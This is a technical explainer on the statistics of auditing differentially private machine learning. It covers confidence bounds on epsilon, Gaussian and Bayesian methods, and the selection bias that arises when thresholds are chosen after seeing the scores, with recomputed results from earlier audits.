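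Jagielski and colleagues stress that their confidence level concerns only the randomness of repeated sampling and doesn't rest on any model of the algorithm. The auditor needs independent trials and a threshold fixed without looking at them, because the confidence level no longer holds if the best threshold is chosen afterwards. The auditor doesn't need to know how the network learns or how the scores are distributed.

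The 95 percent confidence level also limits only how often the lower bound exceeds the true epsilon. The bound may still be far too low, and an auditor who always reported zero would never be wrong. *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms* (2026), on software that releases data about networks, therefore treats a bound below the claimed epsilon as inconclusive.

### Seventeen true positives and two false ones

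The CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversary Instantiation*, at a theoretical epsilon of 4, shows how much the allowance for luck can cost. In 1,000 trials of each kind, its rates of 1.7 and 0.2 percent come to 17 true positives and 2 false positives. With δ at 10⁻⁵, the observed rates give

$$\ln\frac{0.017-0.00001}{0.002} \approx 2.1 .$$

At 95 percent confidence, the false positive rate could be as high as 0.72 percent and the true positive rate as low as 0.99 percent. With those values, the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate falls from 8.5 to less than 1.4, and the lower bound on epsilon falls to about 0.32. Nasr and colleagues report 0.31.

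Most of the loss comes from the two false positives. The upper limit on their rate is 3.6 times the observed rate, which lowers the bound by about 1.3. Uncertainty about the 17 true positives lowers it by another 0.5. Ten times as many trials with the same rates would have given a bound of about 1.55.

Roughly half of the gap between 0.31 and 4 comes from running too few trials. The other half would remain after infinitely many trials if the observed rates were the true ones, and it reflects either a weak attack or a loose proof. A reader who sees only the final 0.31 cannot separate the two halves, which is a good reason to publish the counts as well.

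### No errors at all

Even a perfect distinguisher cannot support an arbitrarily large bound. With zero errors in n trials, the equation for the upper limit reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = γ/2, so p = 1 − (γ/2)^{1/n}. If there are n trials of each kind, and δ is small enough to ignore, the bound is

$$\ln\frac{1-p}{p} = -\ln\!\left[\left(\frac{2}{\gamma}\right)^{1/n}-1\right] \approx \ln\frac{n}{\ln(2/\gamma)} .$$

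At 95 percent confidence, ln(2/γ) is ln 40, or about 3.7, so the ceiling on the audit's lower bound is roughly ln(n/3.7) for n trials. For 1,000 trials it is 5.60, as Nasr and colleagues report. Jagielski and colleagues used 500 trials at 99 percent confidence, so 5.3 replaces 3.7 and the ceiling is 4.54. When they removed the noise from training and started every run from the same parameters, the distinguisher made no mistakes, and the audit reported the ceiling of 4.54 although the theoretical epsilon was infinite.

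Some experiments also used up to eight copies of the canary. Since the guarantee for k records allows roughly k times the epsilon, the auditor has to divide the logarithm by k, which also lowers the largest bound the trials can support. With eight copies, 500 trials of each kind with no errors would support a bound of only 0.57.

To raise the ceiling by 1, the auditor must multiply the number of trials by e, or about 2.7. A ceiling of 8 takes 3.7 × e⁸, or roughly 11,000, trials of each kind. A ceiling of 16, the epsilon used for some language models, takes about 33 million. Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99.9 percent lowers the ceiling by only about 0.7, which the auditor can offset by doubling the number of trials.

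With 1,000 trials of each kind, the direct formula cannot refute a claimed epsilon of 8, even if a bug has removed the noise completely. If a fair coin assigns 1,000 runs between the two cases, each case gets about 500 and the highest possible bound is 4.9. An auditor could reach a given bound with fewer runs by dividing them unevenly, because when there are no errors the bound depends almost entirely on the limit on the false positive rate. For example, 11,000 runs without the canary and 1,000 with it would allow a bound of almost exactly 8.

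But 11,000 trials is a minimum, and an audit of a correct program with a true epsilon of 8 would almost never give a bound of 8 with so few. When the two error rates are equal, the guarantee requires each to be at least 0.034 percent, so the best possible distinguisher would average between three and four errors of each kind. Four of each would give a bound of about 7. To get within 0.2 of the true value, the auditor would need about 300,000 trials per case, enough to see around 100 errors of each kind.

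Each of those trials is a complete training run. Nasr and colleagues reported in 2021 that their experiments took 3,000 GPU hours, or about five days on 24 GPUs, for three datasets and four values of epsilon. If those hours were divided evenly, each setting took 250 GPU hours, for small networks. At the same rate, 11,000 trials of each kind would take 2,750 GPU hours, and 300,000 would take 75,000. Aketi and colleagues could run a million trials for each case because a trial in their audit produces a noisy histogram of votes and does not train a network. Modi and colleagues warn that the Clopper–Pearson correction "can dramatically loosen the audit" unless the number of runs is very large.

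### Why a small delta makes it worse

The bound can be far too low even when the allowance for luck is small. Suppose the score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 without the canary and on 2 with it. A cut-off at the midpoint, 1, gives 159 errors in 1,000 trials without the canary and 159 in 1,000 trials with it. The observed error rates give an epsilon of 1.67. Using the upper limit on each error rate, 18.3 percent, gives a bound of about 1.5, so the allowance for luck lowers the result by less than 0.2.

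Yet an algorithm whose output was exactly this score would have a true epsilon of about 10 at a δ of 10⁻⁵. The distinguisher isn't at fault, because no test of this score has a lower total error rate. The trouble is that common outcomes reveal little about epsilon. A score of 1.5 is e times as probable with the canary as without it, and a score of 6 is e¹⁰ times as probable. Moving the cut-off up shows how the implied epsilon depends on ever rarer outcomes:

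| Cut-off | "Present" with the canary | "Present" without the canary | Epsilon from the exact rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 1 run in 6 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 16% | 1 run in 740 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 1 run in 32,000 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 0.13% | 1 run in 3.5 million | 8.4 |
| 6 | 0.003% | 1 run in 1 billion | 10.0 |

With 1,000 trials of each kind, a cut-off of 2.7 chosen in advance would typically yield about 242 true positives and 3 false positives, which gives a lower bound on epsilon of 3.2. Raising the cut-off further doesn't help much, because the number of true positives keeps falling while the upper limit on the false positive rate cannot drop below 0.37 percent, however rare false positives really are.

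The size of δ determines how far into the tail the auditor has to look. The direct formula subtracts δ from the probability of a correct guess, so outcomes rarer than δ contribute nothing and the others are mostly unaffected. If δ were 0.01, the same two bell curves would have an epsilon of about 6, and the most revealing cut-off would be 4, where a false positive occurs once in 32,000 runs. Lowering δ to 10⁻⁵ allows rarer and more revealing outcomes to count. The true epsilon rises to 10, but an auditor would need billions of runs to confirm it this way. Beyond a cut-off of about 6.3, even true positives are rarer than δ, and the formula gives no lower bound.

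In an audit of a few thousand runs, δ has almost no effect on the computed lower bound. In the CIFAR-10 example, setting δ to zero would have changed the bound by about 0.001. But δ has a large effect on the theoretical epsilon, which depends on outcomes that the auditor will probably never see.

In *Tight Auditing*, Nasr and colleagues measured the difference in a worst-case setting, where the dataset was empty apart from the canary and the auditor saw every update. They needed 100 million observations to get close to the theoretical epsilon with the direct formula, but only 1,000 when they assumed a Gaussian trade-off curve.

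## Can the same trials support a larger bound?

A thousand trials can support a much larger bound if the auditor knows how the rates of common errors determine the rates of rare ones. The direct formula doesn't use this relationship, so an auditor who relies on it has to observe one-in-a-billion outcomes to learn about them. But DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise, and an auditor who knows that two distributions are bell curves of equal width can calculate the tails from the middles.

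### One curve, many pairs of epsilon and delta

For any two distributions of outputs, the trade-off curve shows the lowest false negative rate that any test can reach at each false positive rate. Dong, Roth and Su (2019) based a definition of privacy on this curve in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*. They fix a curve f and require that, for every pair of neighbouring datasets, the algorithm's trade-off curve never falls below f. An (ε, δ) guarantee is the special case in which f consists of the two straight lines from the earlier plot of error rates. In μ-Gaussian differential privacy, f is the curve for telling apart two bell curves with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and μ:

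$$G_\mu(\alpha) = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \mu\big),$$

where α is the false positive rate, Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. A DP-SGD step that includes every record satisfies this with μ = 1/σ. Over several steps the squares of μ add up, so T such steps give μ = √T/σ.

A Gaussian mechanism has many (ε, δ) guarantees, and each gives two straight lines that each touch the curve at one point. When δ is small, those points are at extreme error rates. The table gives three examples at δ = 10⁻⁵. Its second and third columns describe a test whose two error rates are equal, and the last column gives the false positive rate at which the steeper line touches the curve.

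| μ | Equal error rates | Epsilon from those rates | Epsilon at δ = 10⁻⁵ | False positives at the touching point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1 run in 90,000 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.8 | 4.4 | 1 run in 1.9 million |
| 2 | 16% | 1.7 | 10.0 | 1 run in 1 billion |

Everywhere else, the straight lines allow much better attacks than the algorithm does. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) give the example of an image classifier trained with DP-SGD in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*. At a false positive rate of 10 percent, the exact curve limits the true positive rate to 61 percent. The classifier's epsilon at a δ of 10⁻⁵, used alone, limits it only to 99.95 percent.

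An auditor can therefore run the best possible attack and still report an epsilon that is too low. In *Tight Auditing*, Nasr and colleagues describe a Gaussian mechanism with an epsilon of 1 and an attack that guesses "present" in about 31 percent of runs with the canary and 23 percent without it. No attack can achieve a higher true positive rate at that false positive rate, but the direct formula gives a lower bound of 0.3, even with infinitely many trials.

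### From error rates to mu, and from mu to epsilon

If the scores follow the two bell curves, a cut-off t gives a false positive rate of 1 − Φ(t) and a false negative rate of Φ(t − μ). Solving each equation for the cut-off and subtracting eliminates t. The auditor then replaces the unknown rates with their upper limits, as before:

$$\mu_{\text{low}} = \Phi^{-1}(1-\text{FPR limit}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{FNR limit}).$$

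To convert this to an epsilon, the auditor uses an exact formula from Dong and colleagues. A mechanism is μ-Gaussian differentially private if and only if it satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy for every ε ≥ 0 with

$$\delta = \Phi(\mu - t) - e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi(-t), \qquad \text{where } t = \frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}+\frac{\mu}{2}.$$

Here t is the cut-off at which a score is e^ε times as likely with the canary as without it. Because δ falls as ε rises, a computer can quickly find the ε for a chosen δ.

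In the earlier example, 159 errors in 1,000 trials of each kind gave an upper limit of 18.3 percent on both error rates and a direct lower bound on epsilon of about 1.5. The same limits give a μ of 0.904 + 0.904, or about 1.81, which converts to an epsilon of about 8.8 at a δ of 10⁻⁵. The true values are μ = 2 and an epsilon of about 10. Both calculations use the same counts and the same allowance for luck, so the increase from 1.5 to 8.8 comes entirely from the assumed curve.

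Every cut-off would give the same μ if the error rates were known exactly. When they are estimated from a finite number of trials, cut-offs near the middle work better because they produce more errors to count. At the earlier cut-off of 2.7, 242 true positives and 3 false positives gave a direct bound of 3.2, which the Gaussian route raises to about 7.6. The midpoint gives 8.8 by the Gaussian route, even though its direct bound is lower.

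Assuming the curve also let Nasr and colleagues get a tight bound in their worst-case setting from only 1,000 observations, whereas the direct formula needed 100 million. In a related test with 5,000 observations, the direct formula gave a bound of zero at the cut-off that would be best if the rates were known exactly, because too few scores lay that far out.

The assumption helps much less when successes are rare. The CIFAR-10 audit with 17 true positives and 2 false positives gave a direct bound of 0.32. Its observed rates correspond to a μ of 0.76 and an epsilon of about 3.2, not far below the theoretical 4. But after allowing for chance, μ falls to 0.12 and the bound is only 0.40.

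### What the auditor has assumed

Only the second step, from μ to epsilon, depends on the shape of the algorithm's true curve. μ_low is a valid lower bound on the μ of any Gaussian guarantee the algorithm satisfies, because that guarantee's curve cannot lie above a pair of error rates that a real test achieved. But the Gaussian curve through that pair gives the tails of the true curve only if the true curve is also Gaussian.

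If the Gaussian assumption is wrong, the resulting epsilon can be far too high. Suppose a program outputs only a yes or no about whether the canary was in the data, and is right 75 percent of the time whether or not it was. Its epsilon is ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1, even when δ is zero. Under the Gaussian assumption, the 25 percent error rates give a μ of 1.35 and an epsilon of about 6.2. More trials would not correct the mistake, because a Gaussian mechanism with a μ of 1.35 can produce the same error rates.

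An auditor who only wants to test a proof can avoid this risk if the proof establishes a whole trade-off curve. Error rates below the proven curve contradict the proof, whatever the true curve looks like. For example, a program with a proven μ of 1 should have an epsilon of at most 4.4 at a δ of 10⁻⁵. The direct bound of 1.5 from the 159-errors example would be consistent with that, but a μ_low of 1.81 would show, at 95 percent confidence, that the code or the proof is wrong. The auditor would still not know the true epsilon at that δ.

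### Sampling and hidden updates

In practice, DP-SGD usually samples its batches at random, which means that even a single step is not exactly Gaussian. Modi and colleagues call inferring a whole Gaussian curve from one pair of error rates "GDP extrapolation" and describe it as a heuristic unless the true curve is Gaussian. An appendix to their paper gives two counterexamples.

In the first example, the dataset has one record, whose value is 0 or 1. The algorithm includes the record with probability one half, adds standard Gaussian noise and publishes the result. The output follows a bell curve centred on 0 if the value is 0, and an equal mixture of bell curves centred on 0 and 1 if the value is 1. Because the algorithm ignores the record half the time, every output is at least half as probable under the mixture as under the single bell curve. For two shifted bell curves, that ratio gets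 arbitrarily close to zero for very low outputs, so no value of μ reproduces the algorithm's ratios.

The second counterexample has no sampling. The algorithm draws a secret Gaussian number that doesn't depend on the data. If the number is positive, it publishes the record's value plus fresh noise, and otherwise it publishes only noise. The output has the same mixture distribution as before. An auditor with only final-model access therefore cannot assume a Gaussian curve just because every step adds Gaussian noise.

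These examples show that the shape is wrong, but not that the bound is too high. In the first example, a cut-off of 0.5 gives a false positive rate of 31 percent and a false negative rate of 50 percent. From these rates, the Gaussian route gives an epsilon of 2.0 at a δ of 10⁻⁵, while the true value is about 3.5. The extrapolation overstates epsilon only at cut-offs so high that false positives occur about once in a million runs. An audit of a few thousand trials would never use such cut-offs, so the method gives a valid but loose bound here.

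Composed DP-SGD can also be expected to be nearly Gaussian. Dong and colleagues prove a central limit theorem for privacy, which shows that the combined trade-off curve of many slightly revealing steps approaches a Gaussian one. Gomez and colleagues measured how close it comes for the image classifier mentioned above, which was trained with σ = 9.4 for 2,000 steps at a sampling probability of about one third. They computed the exact curve numerically and found that μ = 1.57 was the smallest value whose Gaussian curve never rises above it. Moving the exact curve down and to the left by about 0.001 was enough to bring it below the Gaussian one. Their rule of thumb is that this shift stays under 0.01 if σ is at least 2 and training lasts at least 400 steps.

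A shift of 0.01 is small relative to a false positive rate of 10 percent but enormous relative to a rate of one in a billion, and epsilon is determined at such low rates. So the rule of thumb alone doesn't justify extrapolating to a δ of 10⁻⁵, although Gomez and colleagues also plotted their examples on logarithmic scales and found close agreement. A Gaussian curve that slightly overstates the leakage is safe for a guarantee, but it could make an auditor's lower bound too high. The central limit theorem also assumes that the observer sees the output of every step, so it doesn't cover an observer who sees only the final model.

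For training with many sampled steps, Nasr and colleagues replace the Gaussian curve with one computed from the privacy loss distribution, the full distribution that newer accountants track. They do this partly because the central limit approximation can substantially underestimate epsilon. The accountant gives the exact epsilon at any chosen δ, and each pair of epsilon and δ defines two straight lines. The highest line at each false positive rate approximates the trade-off curve from below. (Their pseudocode takes the lowest line, which looks like a mistake.) Ten values of δ give a good approximation, with an error of around 0.1 in epsilon.

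An auditor can then treat the noise level as the only unknown, vary it in the accountant until the computed curve passes through the measured pair of error limits, and report the epsilon for that noise level. This method accounts for sampling correctly, but it assumes that the program uses the stated sampling probability and number of steps.

The computed curve can still differ from what a particular test achieves. Nasr and colleagues collected 10,000 observations from a Gaussian mechanism that included the canary with probability one quarter. Both the Gaussian curve and the curve from the privacy loss distribution fit the measured error rates poorly, especially at higher false positive rates, so the choice of cut-off mattered again. They therefore usually put the canary in every batch when looking for bugs. The scores are then Gaussian and almost any cut-off works, but the audit no longer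 tests the sampling code.

### Treating the two error rates together

Another way to raise the bound is to make a less conservative allowance for chance. The direct method sets a separate upper limit on each error rate and then assumes that both rates are at their limits, which is less likely than either one being at its limit.

In *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy*, Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2022) assign a probability distribution to each unknown error rate. Each distribution starts as Beta(½, ½), a standard choice when little is known in advance, and becomes Beta(k + ½, n − k + ½) after k errors in n trials. Multiplying the two distributions gives a joint density over pairs of error rates. For any ε, integrating this density over the privacy region for (ε, δ) gives the probability that the attack's epsilon is at most ε. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the resulting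 distribution of the attack's epsilon form a 90 percent credible interval.

In their worked example, 100 trials of each kind produce 35 false negatives and 25 false positives. They report a credible interval for epsilon of 0.52 to 1.27, compared with 0.30 to 1.49 from separate intervals for the two rates. The 0.52 seems to be a miscalculation. By their definition it should be about 0.67, since the probability of a value below 0.52 is under 1 percent.

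In a simulation with an attack that is right 60 percent of the time, the Bayesian method needed just over 500 trials to estimate epsilon to within 0.15, compared with about 1,500 for the Clopper–Pearson method. On trained image and text classifiers, the Bayesian interval was 34 to 40 percent narrower wherever the Clopper–Pearson interval was finite. The upper end of the Bayesian interval applies only to the attack used, because a stronger attack could reveal more.

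A 95 percent credible bound means that, given the prior and the observed counts, epsilon has a 95 percent probability of being higher. Unlike a confidence bound, it doesn't guarantee a failure rate of at most 5 percent over repeated audits. In the 159-errors example, the test's exact error rates give an epsilon of 1.67 by the direct formula. A normal approximation suggests that a 95 percent credible bound would exceed 1.67 in about 15 percent of repeated audits. Epsilon is the larger of two logarithms, one for each error rate, so a count of either kind of error that is low by chance can push the bound too high. The problem mostly disappears if one error rate is clearly smaller than the other.

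The prior matters most when there are few errors. For a perfect attack, which makes no errors in 1,000 trials of each kind, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues give a bound of 5.81 from one-sided Clopper–Pearson limits and 6.25 from limits based on the Beta distributions. Both bounds use the same error counts, so the extra 0.44 comes from the prior and the looser coverage requirement. Nasr and colleagues warn that comparing the two kinds of interval may be slightly unfair.

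The Bayesian method makes better use of the counts but adds no information about rare outcomes. In the example with 159 errors, it gives a lower bound of about 1.59, slightly above the direct bound of 1.5 and far below the Gaussian bound of 8.8. Nasr and colleagues show that an auditor can combine the Bayesian and Gaussian methods by integrating the same density over Gaussian privacy regions.

### Bounding the ratio directly

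Lu, Munoz and colleagues (2022) also avoid separate limits, but without a prior. In *A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, they use the Katz-log interval, which medical researchers developed for comparing risks between two groups. If the auditor guesses "present" in n₁ of N runs with the canary and n₀ of N runs without it, the lower end of the interval is

$$\ln\frac{n_1}{n_0} - z\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_0}-\frac{2}{N}} .$$

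Lu and colleagues set z to 1.96, which gives a two-sided 95 percent interval. A one-sided 95 percent bound, which is comparable to the earlier bounds, uses 1.645.

The gain is greatest when one count is small. With 17 true positives and 2 false positives, the one-sided formula gives 0.91, nearly three times the 0.32 from separate limits. With 841 true positives and 159 false positives, it gives 1.54, compared with 1.50 from separate limits. In simulations by Lu and colleagues, the Katz-log interval covered the true ratio about as often as intended, while the Clopper–Pearson method was far too conservative. But the Katz-log interval relies on a normal approximation, which is hard to trust with only two false positives, and it is undefined when there are none.

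The formula also leaves out δ. Lu and colleagues set δ to zero in all their audits because their trials could not detect probabilities that small. Nasr and colleagues object that the result is then a bound for (ε, 0)-differential privacy. This is a serious formal problem for DP-SGD because Gaussian noise satisfies no finite epsilon when δ is zero, which makes any finite lower bound true but uninformative. But the numerical effect is usually negligible, as it was in the CIFAR-10 example. Lu and colleagues outline a correction that splits the expression into the ratio of the two rates and a term with δ divided by the false positive rate. The second term needs its own confidence limit, which uses up some of the permitted failure probability.

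### Auditing Rényi differential privacy

An auditor can avoid both the cut-off and δ by measuring a different quantity. Many accountants work with Rényi differential privacy, which limits an average over all outcomes. For output distributions P and Q and an order α above 1 (not the false positive rate here), the Rényi divergence is

$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln \int P(x)^{\alpha}\, Q(x)^{1-\alpha}\,dx .$$

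The integral is the average, over outcomes x drawn from Q, of the ratio P(x)/Q(x) raised to the power α. The moments accountant tracks a closely related average. A larger α gives more weight to rare, revealing outcomes. For a Gaussian mechanism, the largest divergence between neighbouring datasets is αμ²/2.

Kim, Varshney and Alabi (2026) estimate this divergence directly in *Optimal Guarantees for Auditing Rényi Differentially Private Machine Learning*. They train 500 models with the canary and 500 without it, and record each model's loss on the canary. They train a small neural network to assign a number to each loss, maximizing a formula called a variational representation. If the averages in this formula were exact, its value could not exceed the true divergence, and an imperfect network would give too low a value. With only 500 losses per group, the averages are inexact and the network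 can fit chance patterns, so the estimate can also be too high.

Kim and colleagues tested models trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with every record in every batch. At an order of 1.25 and a μ of 1, the theoretical divergence is 0.625. They estimated 0.47 on MNIST and 0.55 on CIFAR-10. An earlier audit, whose results they converted to Rényi terms with the Gaussian formula, gave 0.27 and 0.29. At an order of 2 and a theoretical divergence of 10, the new method gave 2.7 on MNIST and 2.8 on CIFAR-10, which was worse than the earlier audit's 5.3 and 6.6. They didn't test orders above 2 because this kind of estimator becomes inaccurate there.

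The reported values are estimates with no margin subtracted for sampling error, so they are not comparable to a 95 percent confidence bound. The paper derives confidence margins, but they are very wide. The simplest is ln(1/β)/(α − 1), where β is the permitted failure probability and α is the order, and it applies to an auditor who knows the probability ratio exactly. At 95 percent confidence, this margin is 3.0 at order 2 and 12 at order 1.25. In both cases it is larger than any of the new method's estimates at that order.

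A high Rényi divergence also doesn't imply a high epsilon at a given δ. The standard conversion turns an upper bound on the divergence into an upper bound on epsilon, but it doesn't work for lower bounds. An algorithm that exposed a record with probability less than δ could have an infinite divergence and still satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy with a small epsilon. A direct Rényi audit can therefore contradict a claimed Rényi guarantee, but converting its result into an empirical epsilon again requires an assumption about the shape of the curve.

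## When does a reported bound fail to hold at its stated confidence?

A lower bound can be too high even if the trials are independent and the Gaussian assumption is correct. The usual cause is selection bias from choosing the threshold after seeing the scores. The auditor records the score from every training run, calculates a bound at each possible threshold and reports the largest. Each bound has at most a 5 percent chance of exceeding the true epsilon, but the largest exceeds it whenever any of them does.

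If an auditor tried 20 thresholds and the resulting bounds were independent, the chance of at least one failure could be as high as 64 percent. Bounds from the same scores are far from independent, because two neighbouring thresholds classify almost all the runs the same way. The true chance is therefore lower, but still large enough to matter.

Dorseuil and colleagues list several well-known audits that appear to use this procedure without a correction, including those by Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues and by Nasr and colleagues in *Tight Auditing*. Jagielski and colleagues, and Lu and colleagues, avoided the problem by choosing the threshold on separate runs. Few people noticed the bias because most audits produce bounds so far below the theoretical epsilon that even an inflated bound did not contradict the proof.

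### Why "every threshold gives the same mu" doesn't help

Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that a bound is "technically not valid" if the threshold is chosen using the same observations as the bound. They argue that the Gaussian method makes this harmless, because two bell curves of equal width give the same μ at every threshold. With 5,000 observations, they found roughly the same bound wherever they put the threshold and concluded that separate data were unnecessary. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, also say that a valid bound needs separate observations, but they choose the threshold on the same scores, arguing that any threshold is "equally likely" to give the largest bound.

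But only the true error rates give the same μ at every cut-off. In the earlier example, with a μ of 2 and 1,000 trials of each kind, a cut-off of 1.5 should give about 67 false positives and 309 false negatives. If chance produces only 55 false positives, the observed rates give a μ of 2.10 at that cut-off, while other cut-offs may give 1.95 or 2.00. Since the true μ is 2 at all of them, these differences come entirely from chance, and an auditor who picks the largest bound tends to pick a cut-off where chance has raised the estimate. The constant true μ does mean that an auditor can fix any reasonable cut-off in advance and lose little.

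Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, give a different justification for choosing the threshold on the same 5,000 models used to estimate its error rates, which they did to save computation. They say this is not an issue because differential privacy holds against any classifier. Differential privacy does limit the true error rates of every classifier, including one chosen afterwards, but measuring a classifier's error rates on the scores used to choose it makes them look lower than they would be on new runs.

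As an extreme example of this mistake, suppose the auditor guesses "present" only if a score exactly matches one already recorded in a run with the canary. If no two scores are identical, this rule makes no errors on the recorded runs. With 2,500 runs of each kind, the direct formula would give a lower bound on epsilon of about 6.5, even if the training program never used the canary. On new runs, the rule would almost never guess "present". Considering only thresholds prevents an error this extreme, but it doesn't remove the bias.

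### How often the bound is too high

To measure the bias, Dorseuil and colleagues simulated audits in which they knew the true answer. They drew scores from a bell curve centred on 0 for runs without the canary and on μ for runs with it, so a threshold was the best possible test. For each combination of μ and number of trials, they ran 10,000 audits at 95 percent confidence and counted how often the largest bound exceeded the true μ:

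| True μ | 100 trials of each kind | 1,000 trials | 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 8.2% | 13.4% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 9.0% | 16.4% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 8.9% | 19.4% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 3.4% | 15.3% |

The failure rate should be at most 5 percent. With 100 trials of each kind, even an attack that makes no errors gives a μ of at most 3.6. No bound could have exceeded 4, so the zero in the bottom row is not evidence in the method's favor.

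With more trials, the reported bound is more likely to be too high, but by a smaller amount. A larger sample offers more thresholds to choose from, and the allowance for sampling error shrinks along with the error. With a μ of 2 and 10,000 trials of each kind, the allowance at the midpoint is only about 0.06 in epsilon, so a bound that is too high is unlikely to be off by much.

Choosing the threshold after seeing the results raises the failure rate by more than a comparison with the allowed 5 percent suggests, because the two limits together are conservative. When the simulated auditor fixed the threshold in advance, the bound failed in at most 0.3 percent of audits. The bound on μ fails only if the combined sampling error in the two counts exceeds the sum of their separate allowances, and a normal approximation puts the chance of that at about 0.3 percent. In the worst setting, choosing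 the threshold afterwards made failure about 80 times as likely.

Raising the nominal confidence level reduces the problem but does not solve it. At 99 percent confidence, the uncorrected bound failed no more than the permitted 1 percent of the time with 1,000 trials of each kind, but up to 3 percent of the time with 10,000.

According to the abstract of the same work, earlier audits "violate the theoretical upper bounds" up to four times more often than their confidence level implies. That figure comes from the simulation. Dorseuil and colleagues did not measure failure rates on trained networks, where the true epsilon is unknown and each audit would have to be repeated many times.

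### Valid ways to choose a threshold

Five methods keep the stated confidence, but each has a drawback. For a sense of scale, the true epsilon in the earlier example, with 159 errors of each kind in 1,000 trials, is about 10 at a δ of 10⁻⁵, while the Gaussian method with a threshold fixed at the midpoint gives a lower bound of 8.8.

**Fixing the threshold in advance** uses every trial and needs no correction, but the auditor may choose a poor threshold. An auditor who measures a normalized dot product knows that the midpoint is ½, whereas the typical loss on a canary depends on the network and the training. The auditor can fix a rank instead of a value, for example by placing the threshold so that 50 of the 1,000 runs without the canary score above it. The usual Clopper–Pearson limit on the false positive rate still holds, as Dorseuil and colleagues note. The rank may still be a poor choice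 if the true trade-off curve is not Gaussian.

The auditor can use a holdout split, picking the threshold on some of the runs and calculating the bound from the rest. With half the runs in each part, the bound in the example falls to about 8.3. The threshold is also noisy, because it depends on fewer runs and on the particular split.

With a Bonferroni correction, the auditor lists m thresholds before seeing any scores and divides the permitted failure probability by m. All m bounds then hold together with 95 percent confidence, so the auditor can report the largest. In the example, the bound falls to about 8.2 with 20 thresholds and 7.7 with 1,000. The bound falls slowly as m grows, but the correction lowers it more than necessary because it ignores the similarity between neighbouring thresholds.

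**Use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) band.** This inequality limits how far an observed distribution can be from the true one at every point at once, so the auditor needs no list of thresholds. If n is the number of runs of one kind and γ is the permitted failure probability for the whole audit, then with probability at least 1 − γ/2,

$$\text{true error rate} \le \text{observed error rate} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\gamma)}{2n}} \quad \text{at every threshold.}$$

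With 1,000 runs and γ = 0.05, the DKW band adds 4.3 percentage points to the estimated error rate. This is tolerable for a cut-off near the midpoint, where the bound in the example is about 8.0, but it weakens the bound considerably when errors are rare. The earlier cut-off of 2.7, if chosen in advance, gave a direct bound of 3.2 from 242 true positives and 3 false positives. The DKW band raises the upper limit on the false positive rate from 0.9 to 4.6 percent, which lowers the direct bound to about 1.5. The band therefore works much better with the Gaussian method than with the direct formula.

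The auditor can also use K-fold selection. This divides the scores into K parts, chooses a threshold on one part and calculates a bound from the others, then repeats the process for each part. The largest of the K bounds is valid if each has a failure probability of γ/K. With K = 5, each bound uses 80 percent of the runs at 99 percent confidence. In the example, a typical bound among the five is about 8.3, similar to the holdout result, but the outcome depends less on a single split.

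Dorseuil and colleagues suggest K-fold selection as a default because, in every experiment on trained models, it ranked first or second among the valid methods they compared. They also warn auditors to choose the method before seeing the scores, since reporting the largest of several valid bounds brings the bias back.

The same reasoning applies to any choice that affects the result. If an auditor tries ten canaries or three score functions and reports the best outcome from the runs used to compare them, the selection also favors results that looked good by chance. Modi and colleagues tuned their settings on separate models, which they discarded before the audit.

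### Earlier audits, recomputed

Dorseuil and colleagues reran six earlier audits and applied both the original and the valid methods to the same scores. The table omits the two one-run audits and gives averages over 16 repetitions for the other four, at a δ of 10⁻⁵. The confidence level is 95 percent, except for Jagielski and colleagues' audit, which used 99 percent.

| Audit | Theoretical epsilon | Original method | Best valid method |
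|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | 1 | 0.54 | 0.04 (K-fold) |
| | 4 | 3.11 | 1.84 (DKW) |
| | 8 | 6.83 | 5.38 (DKW) |
| | 16 | 14.08 | 11.95 (DKW) |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | 1 | 0.63 | 0.16 (DKW) |
| | 10 | 9.14 | 8.06 (K-fold) |
| Cebere and colleagues | 1 | 0.72 | 0.49 (DKW) |
| | 24 | 20.02 | 18.94 (K-fold) |
| Jagielski and colleagues | 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 (K-fold) |
| | 8 | 0.94 | 1.10 (K-fold) |

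The reruns differ from the originals, so these values do not correct the published figures. For one CIFAR-10 network, Nasr and colleagues originally reported 0.77, 3.34, 6.12 and 12.08 at the same four theoretical epsilons. Annamalai and De Cristofaro reported 8.30 at a theoretical epsilon of 10, where the rerun gave 9.14 before correction and 8.06 after it.

The relative drop is largest at a theoretical epsilon of 1, where the trials could support only a very small bound. An epsilon of 1 corresponds to a μ of about 0.27. The rerun of Annamalai and De Cristofaro's audit used 500 models of each kind, which makes the allowance at the midpoint about 0.22. Even a perfect attack with a threshold fixed in advance would typically have given a μ near 0.05, or an epsilon of less than 0.2. Most of the uncorrected bound of 0.63 therefore has no statistical support at 95 percent confidence.

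At higher epsilons, the correction changes how tight an audit looks. In the rerun of Nasr and colleagues' audit, at theoretical epsilons of 4 and above, the uncorrected bounds reached 78 to 88 percent of the theoretical value, while the best valid bounds reached 46 to 75 percent. The valid bounds are too low to support the conclusion a reader would draw from the uncorrected ones, that the proof leaves almost no room for improvement.

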